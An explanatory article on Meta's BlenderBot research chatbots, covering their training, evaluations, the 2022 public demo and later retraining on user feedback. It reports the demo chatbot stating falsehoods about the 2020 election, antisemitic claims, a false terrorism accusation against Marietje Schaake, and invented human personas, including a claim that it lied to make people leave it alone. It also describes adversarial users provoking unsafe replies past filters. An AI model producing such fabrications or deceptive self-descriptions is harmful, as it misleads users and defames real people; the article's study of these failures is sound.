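# Meta's BlenderBot chatbots and the BlenderBot 3 public demo

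## What were the BlenderBot chatbots, and how did they work?

BlenderBot was a series of research chatbots from Facebook AI Research, which became part of Meta AI after Facebook renamed itself Meta in 2021. The three main versions came out in April 2020, July 2021 and August 2022. All three were open-domain chatbots, meant to converse on any subject rather than do a single task such as booking flights. With the third version, Meta also opened a public website where adults in the United States could talk to the chatbot. Later systems have long since surpassed all three versions, and their reported scores are now of historical interest.

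Each BlenderBot had a language model at its core. A language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next piece of text, which lets it write text one piece at a time. The adjustable numbers inside the network are its parameters, and their count is a rough measure of its size. Training usually has two stages. Pre-training runs the network through an enormous body of text of very mixed quality. Fine-tuning then continues the training on a smaller, chosen set of examples to teach the network a particular kind of behaviour. BlenderBot grew a great deal between 2020 and 2022, but the more interesting change was that the language model, which only wrote replies in the first version, also looked things up and kept notes on the people it talked to in later versions.

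### BlenderBot 1: a language model trained to converse

The first BlenderBot came in three sizes, with 90 million, 2.7 billion and 9.4 billion parameters. Roller, Dinan and colleagues (2020) pre-trained the two larger models on 1.5 billion comments from the discussion site Reddit, as described in *Recipes for building an open-domain chatbot*. They trained the models to predict the next comment in a thread from the comments before it. They used simple rules to filter out comments by known bots, deleted comments, comments with web links and some other kinds of junk.

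Reddit covers nearly every subject, but its threads are group discussions, while a chatbot talks with one partner. The fine-tuning data came instead from crowdworkers paid online to converse in pairs. About 140,000 messages were for personality, with two strangers each playing a character described in a few sentences and getting to know one another. Another 50,000 were for empathy, with one speaker describing an emotional situation while the other listened. For knowledge, there were 194,000 messages in which one speaker could draw on Wikipedia. A further 76,000 messages combined all three skills, and one speaker could choose among replies suggested by bots that had each been trained on a single skill.

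Fine-tuning made the model less likely to write unsafe replies, as well as more sociable. Roller and colleagues gave the smallest model conversation openings from Reddit and ran its replies through a safety classifier, a separate model that labels messages safe or unsafe. The classifier flagged 17.8% of replies as unsafe before fine-tuning and 9.5% after it. With openings from the crowdworkers' more polite conversations, the rate fell from 12.1% to 1.6%. The fine-tuned model's replies were therefore flagged about six times as often when the openings came from Reddit. The researchers concluded that filtering the training data would not solve the problem, because language models tend to copy the text they are given and a user could still provoke unsafe replies.

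The way the model generated its replies turned out to matter as much as its training. A language model only supplies probabilities for the next token, or word fragment, and some procedure has to turn those into a message. Roller and colleagues used beam search, which keeps several candidate replies going at once and picks the most probable. But the most probable reply is often short and dull, such as "I don't know", so they adopted a crude remedy and required every reply to be at least 20 tokens long. To test the rule, they had the 2.7-billion-parameter model talk to itself with and without a minimum length, and asked people which conversation was more engaging. People chose the one with the 20-token minimum 83% of the time. A minimum of 5 tokens made hardly any difference, and a minimum of 40 did about as well as 20.

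The main test compared BlenderBot with Meena, a 2.6-billion-parameter chatbot that Google had described earlier in 2020. Google had not released Meena, only records of its conversations, with some toxic ones removed. Roller and colleagues collected 100 conversations between crowdworkers and each version of BlenderBot, all opening with "Hi!" and lasting at least 14 turns. Raters then read a BlenderBot conversation and a Meena conversation side by side. They preferred the 2.7-billion-parameter BlenderBot for a long conversation 75% of the time and said it sounded more human 65% of the time. The largest BlenderBot did no better overall. Raters chose it over Meena 67% of the time on the first question and 66% on the second.

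These wins depended heavily on the length rule. Without it, the same 2.7-billion-parameter network tied with Meena on engagingness, 50% to 50%, and scored slightly lower on humanness, 46% to 54%. Its replies averaged 9.5 tokens without the rule, close to Meena's 10.4, and 21.3 tokens with it. The raters may well have been rewarding longer messages as much as better conversation, though people who talked to the version with longer replies also wrote more themselves, which suggests they were not bored.

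In a comparison with conversations between two humans, the 2.7-billion-parameter model nearly tied, 49% to 51%. Roller and colleagues thought they were much further from solving conversation than that result implied, and they explained why. The model overused stock phrases. "Do you have" appeared 110 times in its 100 conversations, compared with 6 times in the same amount of human chat. If a user mentioned having a dog, the model was liable to say that it had one too and loved walking it. It sometimes contradicted itself, or asked what pets a user had after being told. It also made up facts easily. When asked about Wojciech Zaremba, an AI researcher, it described an Italian footballer.

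A variant that could read Wikipedia got the facts about Zaremba right, but raters liked it less. They still found it more engaging than Meena, but by a smaller margin of 61% to 39%. The researchers attributed this partly to the variant's clumsy use of the knowledge and partly to the test, since conversations that start with "Hi!" and stop after 14 turns rarely get deep enough for knowledge to help.

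In *How "open" are the conversations with open-domain chatbots?*, Doğruöz and Skantze (2022) later measured that weakness. They sorted 50 of the Meena test conversations by type and found that 44 were small talk, as were 49 of 50 conversations between humans under similar instructions, so the weakness came from telling people to just chat. When a tester steered the 2.7-billion-parameter BlenderBot through 16 kinds of conversation, such as asking a favour or making a joint decision, judges preferred a human partner in nearly all of them. This test was only a pilot because it used a single tester.

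### BlenderBot 2: memory and internet search

The first BlenderBot could take in only the last 128 tokens of a conversation, which is a few messages, so it couldn't remember anything earlier, including conversations from previous days. Its knowledge of the world stopped in 2019, when its Reddit data ended. Facebook AI (2021) released the second version, which addressed both limits, on 16 July 2021. The release included two new collections of crowdworker conversations, one to train the chatbot's long-term memory and the other to train its use of a search engine.

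Xu, Szlam and Weston (2021) developed the memory system in *Beyond Goldfish Memory*. They had crowdworkers play the same pair of characters over up to five sessions, as if hours or days had passed between them, and had other workers summarize the points worth keeping from each session. A network was then trained on these summaries to do the same automatically. After each message, it either wrote a short note, such as that the speaker has two children, or output a label meaning there was nothing new to store. Before each reply, a retrieval system scored the stored notes against the current conversation and passed the best matches to the network that wrote the message. Short notes are more practical than full transcripts because there is far less text to search and fit into the model's input.

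To test this, Xu and colleagues had crowdworkers chat with the chatbots as if each chat were the fifth conversation between two acquaintances. One version with the note-taking memory referred back to the human's topics from earlier sessions in 33.8% of its messages, compared with 14.5% for the original BlenderBot. Its average rating was 3.65 out of 5, compared with 3.14. Part of the gain came from training on longer relationships. A model with the new training data and a longer input, but no notes, reached 22.5% and 3.47.

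Komeili, Shuster and Weston (2021) trained two networks for search in *Internet-Augmented Dialogue Generation*. The first read the conversation and wrote a query for an ordinary search engine. The second read the conversation and the pages returned, then wrote the reply. The training examples came from 9,633 conversations in which one crowdworker in each could use a search engine and marked the sentences they found useful. These workers searched on about 85% of their turns.

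Komeili and colleagues compared the searching model with a similar one that had no search. Crowdworkers marked 46.5% of the searching model's messages as knowledgeable and 5.3% as factually incorrect, compared with 38.6% and 7.1% for the model without search. The drop in errors is modest and counts only those the crowdworkers noticed while chatting. Search also introduced new kinds of mistakes. In one conversation, the model had good pages about the rapper Cardi B but mixed up the facts in them, crediting Bruno Mars with work on a song he had no part in. In another, it left the name of a music venue out of its query, so it never found the venue. Sometimes it had the right information but still wrote a bland reply. The researchers also noted that web pages can themselves be false or biased, which better reading would not fix, and that checking facts was a separate field of research.

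These scores are all for the experimental models in the two papers. BlenderBot 2 combined the papers' methods and came in two sizes, with 400 million and 2.7 billion parameters. *BlenderBot 2.0*, the project page on ParlAI, the laboratory's platform for dialogue research, gives safety results for the combined system. On adversarial prompts, at least one automatic tool flagged 5% of the larger model's replies, down from 23.33% for the first BlenderBot at the same size. The developers still advised anyone using BlenderBot 2 to add a safety filter.

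### BlenderBot 3: one model for every step

Meta released BlenderBot 3 in August 2022 in three versions, with 3 billion, 30 billion and 175 billion parameters. It built the two larger versions on OPT, a family of general-purpose language models it had released earlier that year. The largest, OPT-175B, has as many parameters as OpenAI's GPT-3 and more than sixty times as many as the larger BlenderBot 2. Pre-training alone gave it much more information than BlenderBot 2 had. But like any language model, it had no information from pre-training about later events, so BlenderBot 3 kept the search engine and the memory.

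The technical report, *BlenderBot 3* (2022), divides the production of a reply into modules, each of which performs one step, such as writing a search query or recalling a memory. In the research behind BlenderBot 2, separate networks handled the query, the notes and the reply, but in BlenderBot 3 a single network handles them all. The surrounding program selects a module by adding a control code, a short fixed label, to the network's input. During fine-tuning, the examples for each module carried that module's label, so the network learned to produce a search query when given one label and a conversational reply when given another, even if the conversation is identical. The program runs the modules in order and feeds the output of one into the next as plain text.

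For example, suppose a user mentioned in an earlier chat that she reads a lot of crime novels, and now asks whether the library in Larkfield, an imaginary town, has reopened.

| Step | What goes in | What comes out (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Search decision | Her latest message | "Search" |
| Search query | The conversation | "Larkfield library reopening" |
| Search engine (outside the model) | The query | Several web pages, one from a local newspaper |
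| Knowledge | The conversation and the pages | "Larkfield library will reopen on 3 May after repairs to its roof." |
| Memory recall | The conversation and the stored notes | "I read a lot of crime novels." |
| Final reply | The conversation, the knowledge sentence and the note | "It opens again on 3 May, once the roof is fixed. Do you have a crime novel in mind?" |
| New memory | Her latest message | "I use the library in Larkfield." |

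If she had written only that she was tired, the search decision would have been no, and the program would have skipped the query, the pages and the knowledge sentence.

Errors can enter at the knowledge step, which reduces several pages to one useful sentence, usually by copying it. The final reply then relies on that sentence. Suppose the newspaper article is three years old and concerns an earlier closure. Even with a sensible query and a faithfully copied sentence, the fluent, friendly reply would be wrong, and the user would have no particular reason to doubt it. No module compares the sentence with a second source or checks the page's age. A false claim from a conspiracy site could enter the reply in the same way. A safety classifier helps little here because it looks for offensive language, and a false sentence about a library contains none.

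The model can also misread a page that is correct. The technical report prints a real conversation in which BlenderBot 3 did this, the same kind of mistake that Komeili and colleagues had found in a case involving Cardi B. Errors in the memory are reported less often but last longer, because a mistaken note stays in the store and can surface again in a later chat.

In one of the two main tests Meta's researchers ran before the launch, people talked to the chatbots about open-ended tasks and rated the replies. They rated 64.8% of replies from the 175-billion-parameter BlenderBot 3 as good, compared with 33.2% of those from BlenderBot 2. More than a third of BlenderBot 3's replies were therefore not rated good, even though people weren't trying to trip it up. The comparison also slightly favors BlenderBot 3, because only its fine-tuning had included conversations about tasks of this sort.

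The other test compared BlenderBot 3 with InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had fine-tuned to follow instructions and that had no internet access. Raters compared the two models' answers about current events, where a search engine ought to help most. They judged BlenderBot 3's answers more current in 82% of cases and more specific in 76%, but more sensible in only 43%. The two models were about equally truthful, with BlenderBot 3 ahead in 51% of cases.

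The first two figures were repeated more widely than the others. The Decoder's *Blenderbot 3*, a trade press report on the launch, repeated the 82% and the 76% on Meta's authority. They are weaker evidence for the benefits of search than they seem, because the questions told raters to count an answer as more specific if it would be easier to invalidate. An exact date taken from a web page scores well on that measure even if it is wrong, while a vague answer from a model without search scores badly even if everything in it is true. With truth at 51%, search probably made BlenderBot 3's answers newer and more specific but no more reliable than those of a model without it.

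## What did the public demo say, and how often did it go wrong?

On Friday 5 August 2022, Meta opened BlenderBot 3 to any adult in the United States who accepted its terms. Many users tried to make the chatbot go wrong, unlike the people in Meta's main pre-launch tests. By Sunday, people were sharing its false and antisemitic replies on Twitter.

### The safeguards

Before chatting, every user had to tick a box whose text, quoted in Bloomberg's *Meta’s AI Chatbot Repeats Election and Anti-Semitic Conspiracies* (2022), warned that the chatbot was for "research and entertainment only" and would probably make untrue or offensive statements. Users also agreed to report such statements and not to provoke them on purpose. During the conversation, a banner at the top of the screen repeated that the model had problems.

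According to the technical report, *BlenderBot 3*, a safety classifier and a keyword list screened each message from the user. If either flagged the message, the program changed the subject. Otherwise the modules produced a reply, which went through the same two checks, and the program changed the subject if either flagged it. For self-harm and medical topics, the program had messages that Meta had written in advance.

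The change of subject could be abrupt. Uproxx's *Did Meta learn nothing from the failed Tay experiment?* reports that BlenderBot declined to discuss whether Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, was a good CEO, and asked about movies instead. Yet it had already answered a nearly identical question, and had replied "Maybe" when asked whether Zuckerberg would go to prison. Meta warned in its launch post, also called *BlenderBot 3*, that avoiding sensitive topics could make replies seem off-topic or less engaging, so a stricter filter would have replaced some offensive replies with irrelevant ones.

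According to Bloomberg, Meta said that its methods, which included flagging "difficult prompts", had reduced offensive replies by 90%. This figure is hard to interpret without the original rate, and none of the checks tested whether a reply was true.

If a bad reply got through, the user could click a thumbs-down icon and choose a reason from a short menu. Meta's early error rates all come from those clicks.

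### The first five days

The earliest replies to attract attention were about Zuckerberg. Information Age's *Meta director calls new chatbot painful* (2022) reproduces a launch-day tweet in which a user named Max Woolf said the chatbot had opinions about its CEO. Meyer (2022), in *‘It is painful to see some of these offensive responses’*, collected several of these replies for Fortune. They varied between conversations, describing Zuckerberg as anything from "a good businessman" to "too creepy and manipulative". BlenderBot's political statements also varied between conversations. It expressed approval of President Joe Biden in one conversation with Bloomberg and support for Bernie Sanders in another.

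On Sunday 7 August, Jeff Horwitz, a reporter at The Wall Street Journal, posted screenshots of worse replies. BlenderBot had told him that Donald Trump, who lost the 2020 election and left office in January 2021, was still president and "always will be". When Horwitz asked about this, it said it meant "even after his second term ends in 2024", according to Silicon Republic's *Meta’s new AI chatbot thinks Trump is still US president* (2022). In another screenshot, described in *Meta asked users to test its A.I. chatbot* (Hearing, 2022), BlenderBot called Jews "overrepresented among America's super rich". It also said it was "not implausible" that Jewish people controlled the economy, a claim that the Anti-Defamation League, an American group that campaigns against antisemitism, classes as part of a conspiracy theory.

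Other reporters soon got similar replies. Popular Science's *Meta’s new chatbot is already parroting users’ prejudice and misinformation* describes a Monday morning chat in which BlenderBot said that Jews "certainly are" too influential and attributed this to their intelligence and their success in finance. When the reporter objected that this was an old antisemitic conspiracy theory, BlenderBot brought up supposed studies of Jewish intelligence. After a second objection, it apologized, declined to continue and asked about travel plans. The first reply may have got past the filter because it contained no slur or insult and even sounded like praise.

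Joelle Pineau, who ran Meta's fundamental AI research, responded the same day, Tuesday 9 August, in a statement that Meta added to the launch post. She called the offensive replies painful to see but defended public demos as a necessary part of the research. The demo had already collected 70,000 conversations, and she said users had flagged only 0.11% of replies as inappropriate.

Meta kept the demo running, and the false claims continued. On Tuesday Gruber (2022), a technology blogger, asked who had won the 2020 election. BlenderBot answered, "Trump did, but only because of voter fraud." This garbles the conspiracy theory, which holds that fraud cost Trump the election. The model seems more likely to have strung together words that often occur together than to have repeated a complete claim from its sources.

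The chatbot was just as unreliable about itself. *It didn't take long for Meta's new chatbot to say something offensive* (Thorbecke, 2022), a CNN report, describes BlenderBot claiming to be human and to have an Asian wife. It told Popular Science that it had a husband with money troubles, which it blamed on the Biden administration, and told someone else that it was a plumber. The first BlenderBot had invented pets in much the same way. When CNN's reporter caught BlenderBot 3 in a contradiction, it said that it had lied so that people would leave it alone. The model had produced another sentence that a person might plausibly write at that point, not a real confession.

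### The Schaake case

One of the most serious known errors concerned Marietje Schaake, a Dutch politician who sat in the European Parliament for ten years and then became international policy director at Stanford University's Cyber Policy Center. Jen King, a colleague at Stanford, asked BlenderBot 3 a neutral question, "Who is a terrorist?" The New York Times' *What Can You Do When A.I. Lies About You?* (2023) reports that the chatbot replied that this depended on whom you asked, but that according to "some governments and two international organizations" Maria Renske Schaake was one. It then described her political career correctly.

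Schaake couldn't think of any organization that would say such a thing, and was puzzled that the chatbot had used a full name she rarely uses herself. Meta later told The New York Times that the model had combined two unrelated pieces of information into one incorrect sentence. That fits the way BlenderBot worked, since it could have combined a passage about a group that governments class as terrorist with a biography of Schaake, much as BlenderBot 2's experimental predecessor had mixed up facts about Cardi B. But Meta's account doesn't explain why the chatbot brought up Schaake at all, since the question hadn't mentioned her.

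When The Daily Dot asked Meta about the case for *'AI cannot be an excuse'*, a spokesperson supplied a screenshot in which BlenderBot said that Schaake was not a terrorist. The reply began with "No", which suggests that someone had asked about Schaake by name. That is a much easier question, and a good answer to it doesn't show that the original error had been fixed. When The Daily Dot tried to repeat the conversation, the chatbot declined to answer. Later updates seemed to fix the problem.

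Schaake pointed out that a public figure can easily disprove such a claim, but many other people cannot. The case also shows a weakness in relying on users to report errors. King knew Schaake and spotted the mistake at once, but a stranger could have read the same reply, which described her political career accurately, and seen nothing to report.

### Did users teach it to say these things?

Several news reports attributed the replies to what BlenderBot had learned from the public. Popular Science's headline described it as "parroting users' prejudice", and Hearing wrote that it learned from its conversations. The usual comparison was with Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft put on Twitter in 2016. Tay apparently picked up racist and misogynist remarks from Twitter users and began praising Hitler, and Microsoft took it offline within 48 hours.

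The technical report, *BlenderBot 3*, states in a first-page footnote that the model was "not updated online". Its parameters did not change as people talked to it, but Meta planned to use the conversations for retraining later. Silicon UK's *Meta Gathers AI Data As Chatbot Calls Zuckerberg ‘Creepy’* (2022) made this distinction at the time. Conspiracy theories that someone typed into the demo on Friday night therefore could not have changed what it told Horwitz on Sunday.

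Meta had encouraged the confusion by writing in its launch post that the more people interact with the model, "the more it learns from its experiences". A reader would need the footnote to know that the model did not learn during a chat, or even during the first weekend.

Users could influence only their own conversations, through earlier messages and the stored notes. A leading question could therefore draw out a bad answer, and the words "certainly are" suggest that Popular Science had asked whether Jews were too influential. But some failures occurred without leading questions or earlier messages. Gruber quotes an exchange in which a reporter at Insider started a new chat and asked who the current president was. BlenderBot named Trump, and when the reporter brought up Biden, it said that Biden had run in 2020 and lost. The Media Leader's *Meta’s new AI chatbot spouts offensive speech*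 (2022) includes a tweet in which Horwitz said that one reply came from "a fresh browser and a brand new conversation", so old notes or earlier messages are unlikely to have produced it.

The other possible sources are the training data and the search results. The language model had learned from a vast amount of internet text, including Reddit discussions, and such text contains plenty of antisemitism and election denial. It is also out of date. Gary Marcus, an AI researcher, suggested to Thorbecke that BlenderBot called Trump president because he had been president when people wrote most of its training text. That explains the first answer to Insider well, but not the second, because text written before the election could not include its result. The model may have drawn on pages containing election denial. Or, having already named Trump as president, it may have given a second answer consistent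 with the first.

Some of the false claims may also have come directly from web pages that the search returned. Demo users could click on a reply to see the search results or stored notes behind it, which could have shown where some of the claims came from. The news stories quote the replies without that information, so the source of any particular one is mostly a guess.

### How often did it go wrong?

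People share the worst and funniest replies, so the screenshots are a poor guide to how common such replies were. Meta published several rates, and the highest is about ten times the lowest. The technical report gives a figure from before the launch, and Pineau's statement covers the first few days. *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2023) has the fullest data, based on conversations from the first three and a half months.

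| Period | Who judged | Chatbot messages | Inappropriate | Number this implies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before launch | Users, by flagging | 9,197 | 0.16% | About 15 |
| 5–8 August 2022 | Users, by flagging | 260,000 | 0.11% | About 290 |
| 5 August–17 November 2022 | Users, by flagging | 2.76 million | 0.10% | About 2,800 |
| 5 August–17 November 2022 | Crowdworkers, on a sample | About 6,000 | 1.1% | About 70 |

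The first three rows are weak evidence that the chatbot was improving, because the first rests on only about 15 messages. At Pineau's rate, Meta would have expected about 10 such messages in a sample of the same size, and a difference of five could easily be chance.

Pineau's denominator of 260,000 messages is also unclear. The later data average about 12 chatbot messages per conversation, and at that rate 70,000 conversations would have produced around 840,000 messages, over three times as many. Either the early conversations were much shorter or the figure covers only some of them. It may count only messages to the 25% of participants who gave feedback, which would come to roughly the right number, but Pineau didn't say so.

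A larger problem with all the rates based on flags is that most people never flagged anything. In the data from Xu and colleagues, users gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down to fewer than 5% of the chatbot's messages. The 0.1% rate is calculated as if every message without a reaction were acceptable. Dividing the same flags by only the messages that got a reaction raises the rate to 2.3%, but this is no better, because people don't react to messages at random.

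Xu and colleagues therefore had three crowdworkers rate each message in a sample and used the majority judgment. By this measure, 1.1% of the messages were inappropriate, eleven times the rate from flags. The estimate is rough because it is based on about 70 inappropriate messages, but chance could not explain such a wide gap. At that rate, the full 2.76 million messages would include about 30,000 inappropriate replies, or nearly 300 a day.

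The crowdworkers also judged messages that users had flagged as inappropriate and rated 45.8% of them good. Some users may have flagged messages carelessly or out of mischief, and some crowdworkers may have missed what was wrong. If the crowdworkers were right, about 1,500 of the 2,800 flags were justified, which would mean that users flagged around one in twenty of the estimated 30,000 inappropriate messages.

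A rate per message also makes the problem look smaller than it would to someone having a conversation. If each of 12 messages independently had a 1.1% chance of being inappropriate, about one conversation in eight would contain at least one inappropriate message (1 − 0.989^12 ≈ 12%). The true share is probably lower, because bad replies cluster in fewer conversations. A user who asks about an antisemitic answer may well get another, as Popular Science did.

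How often the chatbot went wrong depended a lot on the user. Xu and colleagues called a conversation adversarial if the safety classifier flagged more than 5% of its messages, counting both sides, and standard otherwise. About a quarter of conversations were adversarial. Crowdworkers judged 2.4% of the chatbot's messages inappropriate in adversarial conversations and 0.59% in standard ones. For users' messages, the rates were 23% and 4.8%.

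Xu and colleagues concluded that most of the unsafe replies came from conversations with adversarial users. Of the estimated inappropriate replies, about 19,000 came from adversarial conversations and nearly 12,000, more than a third of the total, came from conversations that Meta classed as standard.

The dividing line is also crude, as the researchers acknowledged. A single flagged message made a conversation of fewer than 20 messages count as adversarial, even if the chatbot wrote that message. The classifier also made mistakes, and Meta later retrained it. With a threshold of 1% instead of 5%, 47% of conversations count as adversarial, and the chatbot's rates become 1.8% in those and 0.3% in the rest.

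None of these figures measures how often BlenderBot said something false. The demo's feedback menu had a single entry for "Nonsensical / Incorrect", so a claim that Trump was still president fell into the same category as gibberish. In her statement, Pineau gave 1.36% for this category but called it only "nonsensical". In the 2023 analysis, crowdworkers could give reasons such as repetition or ignoring the previous message, but they had no separate reason for falsehood, so a fluent, polite but false reply could pass as good.

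The publicity probably made the conversations more hostile. Before the launch, Meta recruited a small group of users through advertisements. Xu and colleagues report that these people had far fewer adversarial conversations than users after the launch, set off the safety classifier less often and talked much less about divisive politics or Meta. After the launch, many conversations were about those subjects, and the researchers attributed part of the change to news stories and social media. They gave no figures for the comparison, though, and people who click on an advertisement may differ from those who seek out a new chatbot. Woolf's tweet about Zuckerberg also dates from launch day, before most of the coverage.

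## Did BlenderBot learn from its users?

Meta opened the demo partly to collect training data. Crowdworkers are expensive, and people paid to chat under a researcher's instructions may not ask for the same things as the public. In the technical report, *BlenderBot 3*, Meta's researchers proposed putting the chatbot online, collecting conversations and ratings from the public, retraining the model in a large batch, and releasing the new version to repeat the cycle. They wanted to learn which training methods worked best and how soon the improvement would level off.

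Besides the thumbs-down, users could give any message a thumbs-up. The thumbs-down menu offered five reasons: off topic, nonsensical or incorrect, rude or inappropriate, spam, and other. After the user chose one, the chatbot sent a ready-made apology and sometimes asked what it should have done better, which the user could answer in their own words. Anyone who didn't want to contribute to the research could untick a box on the chat page.

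### A rehearsal with paid workers

Before the launch, Meta tested the cycle with crowdworkers. In *Learning New Skills after Deployment*, Xu, Ung and colleagues (2022) asked 152 of them what they would want from a chatbot with internet access. Their answers produced 1,108 tasks, such as finding small hypoallergenic dogs or choosing gravel for a driveway. Crowdworkers then attempted these tasks with BlenderBot 2 and several other chatbots.

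The worker rated each reply and, if it was bad, identified the step that had failed. If the search query was poor, the worker wrote a better one. If the chatbot had overlooked something in the search results, the worker marked the relevant passage. For other problems, the worker wrote a better reply. The program used the correction immediately, so the conversation could continue even with a bad chatbot. The resulting collection, FITS, contains more than 14,000 conversations.

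Training BlenderBot 2 on the workers' improved replies raised its share of good replies from 33.2% to 40.3%, and adding their corrections to the faulty modules raised it to 42.0%. Adding those corrections helped SeeKeR more, raising its share from 52.2% to 56.7%. SeeKeR is an experimental Meta chatbot that, like BlenderBot 3, writes out the useful information from web pages as a separate step, and it probably gained more because it could learn directly from corrections to that step. But SeeKeR had scored 49.3% before any training on feedback, higher than BlenderBot 2 scored after it, so its better design helped at least as much as the workers' corrections.

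Simple good-or-bad ratings helped less. With these alone, BlenderBot 2 reached between 36.1% and 37.8%, depending on the training method. The public demo mostly collected this kind of feedback, since users could choose from a menu what was wrong with a reply but not which module had caused the problem. The researchers kept it simple because detailed questions might put off unpaid users.

The researchers also ran a second round of the cycle, using new conversations from the retrained chatbots. SeeKeR's replies then overlapped slightly more with the reference replies, but the researchers measured this improvement only with an automatic word-matching score.

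### Director

BlenderBot 2's best result, 47.0%, came from using Director (Arora, Shuster and colleagues, 2022) to combine the module corrections with the good-or-bad ratings. In Director, a language model has two output layers, or heads, on top of the same network. The first gives each possible next token a probability, as usual. The second is a classifier trained on text that people have labeled good or bad. For each possible next token, it estimates the chance that the text would still count as good with that token added.

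The program combines the two estimates for every token and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

P(token) ∝ P(token according to the language model) × P(good according to the classifier)^γ

γ sets the classifier's influence, and at zero it has none. Suppose the model has written "You are" and the first head gives "stupid" a probability of 60% and "right" 40%. The classifier gives "stupid" a 10% chance of being acceptable and "right" a 90% chance. With γ set to 1, multiplying each word's two probabilities gives 0.06 and 0.36. After rescaling so that they add up to 100%, "stupid" falls to about 14% and "right" rises to about 86%.

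Because both heads share one network, Director runs almost as fast as an ordinary language model. In a small test with toxic prompts, people judged 107 of its 150 replies safe, compared with 54 for the same model without Director.

In the technical report, Meta's researchers wrote that the released version of BlenderBot 3 used the module corrections from FITS "but not yet DIRECTOR". The chatbot had therefore learned from paid users before its launch, but by a simpler method than Meta's publicity implied. The launch post presented Director as part of "our approach", and the release page listed it among the research the chatbot depended on.

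### Ignoring the trolls

Unlike paid workers, some members of the public might give false ratings on purpose. Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, studied this problem with simulated users, each of whom supplied about ten messages labeled safe or unsafe. They trained a safety classifier on 200 of these messages. Its error rate was 4% when every user was honest and 31% when half the users were trolls who gave the wrong label 80% of the time.

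To find the false labels, Ju and colleagues split the messages into several parts. They trained a model on all the parts but one, had it predict the labels in the remaining part, and repeated this for each part. They treated a label as suspect if it disagreed with the prediction. Removing only the suspect labels cut the final error rate to 19%. Removing everything from users with too many suspect labels left it at 23%, because even the trolls labeled some messages correctly. The best method removed everything from the worst users and then the remaining suspect labels, which cut the error rate to 12%. Removing only the false labels, and all of them, would have cut it to 8%.

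No method helped against trolls who wrote only subtly offensive messages and marked them all safe. The error rate with ordinary training was 21%, and the method that had worked best elsewhere raised it to 28%. The researchers suggested that this was partly because the data contained no correctly labeled examples of such messages.

They also tested the idea on 527 messages from 81 real demo conversations. Taking a user's other messages into account again worked better than judging each message alone. But the test covered only spotting bad messages, so it did not show whether the method could spot dishonest ratings.

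### BlenderBot 3x

In June 2023, Meta released a retrained version called BlenderBot 3x, along with much of the data from the demo. According to the project page by Xu and colleagues, the data covered more than 353,000 conversations, with about 6.2 million messages and 155,000 pieces of feedback. Meta included only conversations that users had agreed to share and removed identifying details.

The ratings were informative but noisy. Xu and colleagues found that crowdworkers judged 89.7% of messages with a thumbs-up to be good, compared with 82.5% of messages with no reaction, so a thumbs-up was fairly weak evidence of quality. A thumbs-down was more useful. Crowdworkers judged only 38.4% of messages marked off topic to be good, and 53.2% of those marked nonsensical. Complaints from adversarial conversations were about as reliable as those from standard ones, which suggests that many people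 who were rude to the chatbot still rated it honestly.

Most messages had no rating, so the researchers trained a reward model to predict whether people would rate a message good or bad. They compared models trained on several sets of data and also tested how well each one distinguished safe messages from unsafe ones.

| Training data for the reward model | Accuracy on good or bad | Accuracy on safe or unsafe |
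|---|---|---|
| Public ratings | 80.7% | 79.4% |
| Public ratings, filtered by user | 82.0% | 79.7% |
| Crowdworker ratings | 88.8% | 90.4% |
| Crowdworker and filtered public ratings | 89.2% | 87.6% |
| Crowdworker and public ratings, with older safety data | 87.5% | 98.2% |

About 23,000 crowdworker ratings were thus more useful than 94,000 public ones. The comparison favors the crowdworkers somewhat, because the test measured agreement with other crowdworker ratings and used only messages on which all three raters agreed. Even so, adding the public ratings to the crowdworker ratings helped very little. The gain of 0.4 percentage points amounts to about seven messages at most, if the test drew on the 8% of crowdworker ratings set aside for it, and accuracy on safety fell. For most of the later experiments, Xu and colleagues chose the model in the last row, which was slightly less accurate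 on good and bad replies but much more accurate on safety.

The next step was to train the chatbot itself. Ordinary training can only make a model more likely to produce the text it is given, which is no use for a bad reply. Adolphs, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *The CRINGE Loss*, had developed a method that also makes bad replies less likely. A loss is the number that training tries to reduce. For good replies, the method uses the ordinary loss. For a bad reply, it goes through the tokens one by one and, at each point, picks an alternative from the other tokens that the model considers most likely there. It then compares the model's scores for the two:

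loss = log(1 + e^(score of the bad token − score of the alternative))

If the scores are equal, the loss is about 0.69. It rises to about 3.05 if the bad token scores 3 points higher than the alternative and falls to about 0.05 if it scores 3 points lower. Training therefore pushes the bad token's score below the alternative's and has little further effect once the gap is wide. The method is crude because it penalizes every token in a bad reply, including harmless words, and takes the alternatives from the model's own guesses, which may not be good either. But it is easier than Director to add to an existing model because it requires no second head.

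For the full-size BlenderBot 3x, Xu and colleagues sorted the demo messages into good and bad with the reward model and a retrained safety classifier. They discarded examples labeled good if they came from users who had written unsafe messages, an idea from the troll study. They ran three rounds of training. After the first, they noticed that the reward model missed some obvious faults, such as repeated phrases, and added simple rules to catch them.

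### Did the retraining work?

The full-size model did improve. Xu and colleagues had each version respond in 213 demo conversations and asked crowdworkers to rate the replies. The share of good replies rose from 85.3% for BlenderBot 3 to 88.7%, 90.9% and 94.4% over the three rounds, so the share of bad replies fell by more than half. Inappropriate replies fell from 1.3% to 0.4%, though the conversations had been chosen for their safe contexts. As in the earlier analysis of the demo, a fluent but false reply could count as good.

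The researchers also tested both versions with the public, in 957 conversations. Users gave a thumbs-up to 3.47% of BlenderBot 3x's messages, compared with 2.12% of BlenderBot 3's, and a thumbs-down to 1.40%, compared with 1.63%. If the conversations were about as long as earlier ones and split evenly between the versions, BlenderBot 3x received roughly 200 thumbs-ups to BlenderBot 3's 120, and about 80 thumbs-downs to its 90. The rise in thumbs-ups is probably real, but the fall in thumbs-downs could easily be chance. Users flagged more of the new version's messages as nonsensical, 0.52% compared with 0.38%, whereas the crowdworkers had found fewer nonsensical messages in the new version.

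These results don't show how much the public's ratings contributed, because the full-size model also learned from crowdworker ratings. Experiments with the 3-billion-parameter version of BlenderBot 3 come closer to showing this. The table gives the share of replies that the reward model predicted people would rate good. All the retrained versions also used some other public datasets, which made almost no difference by themselves.

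| Demo data added to the training | Replies predicted good |
|---|---|
| None (original BlenderBot 3) | 83.3% |
| Users' messages, unsorted | 79.0% |
| Chatbot's messages, unsorted | 84.2% |
| Chatbot's messages with the public's own ratings | 85.1% |
| Chatbot's messages, sorted by a reward model trained on public ratings only | 89.5% |
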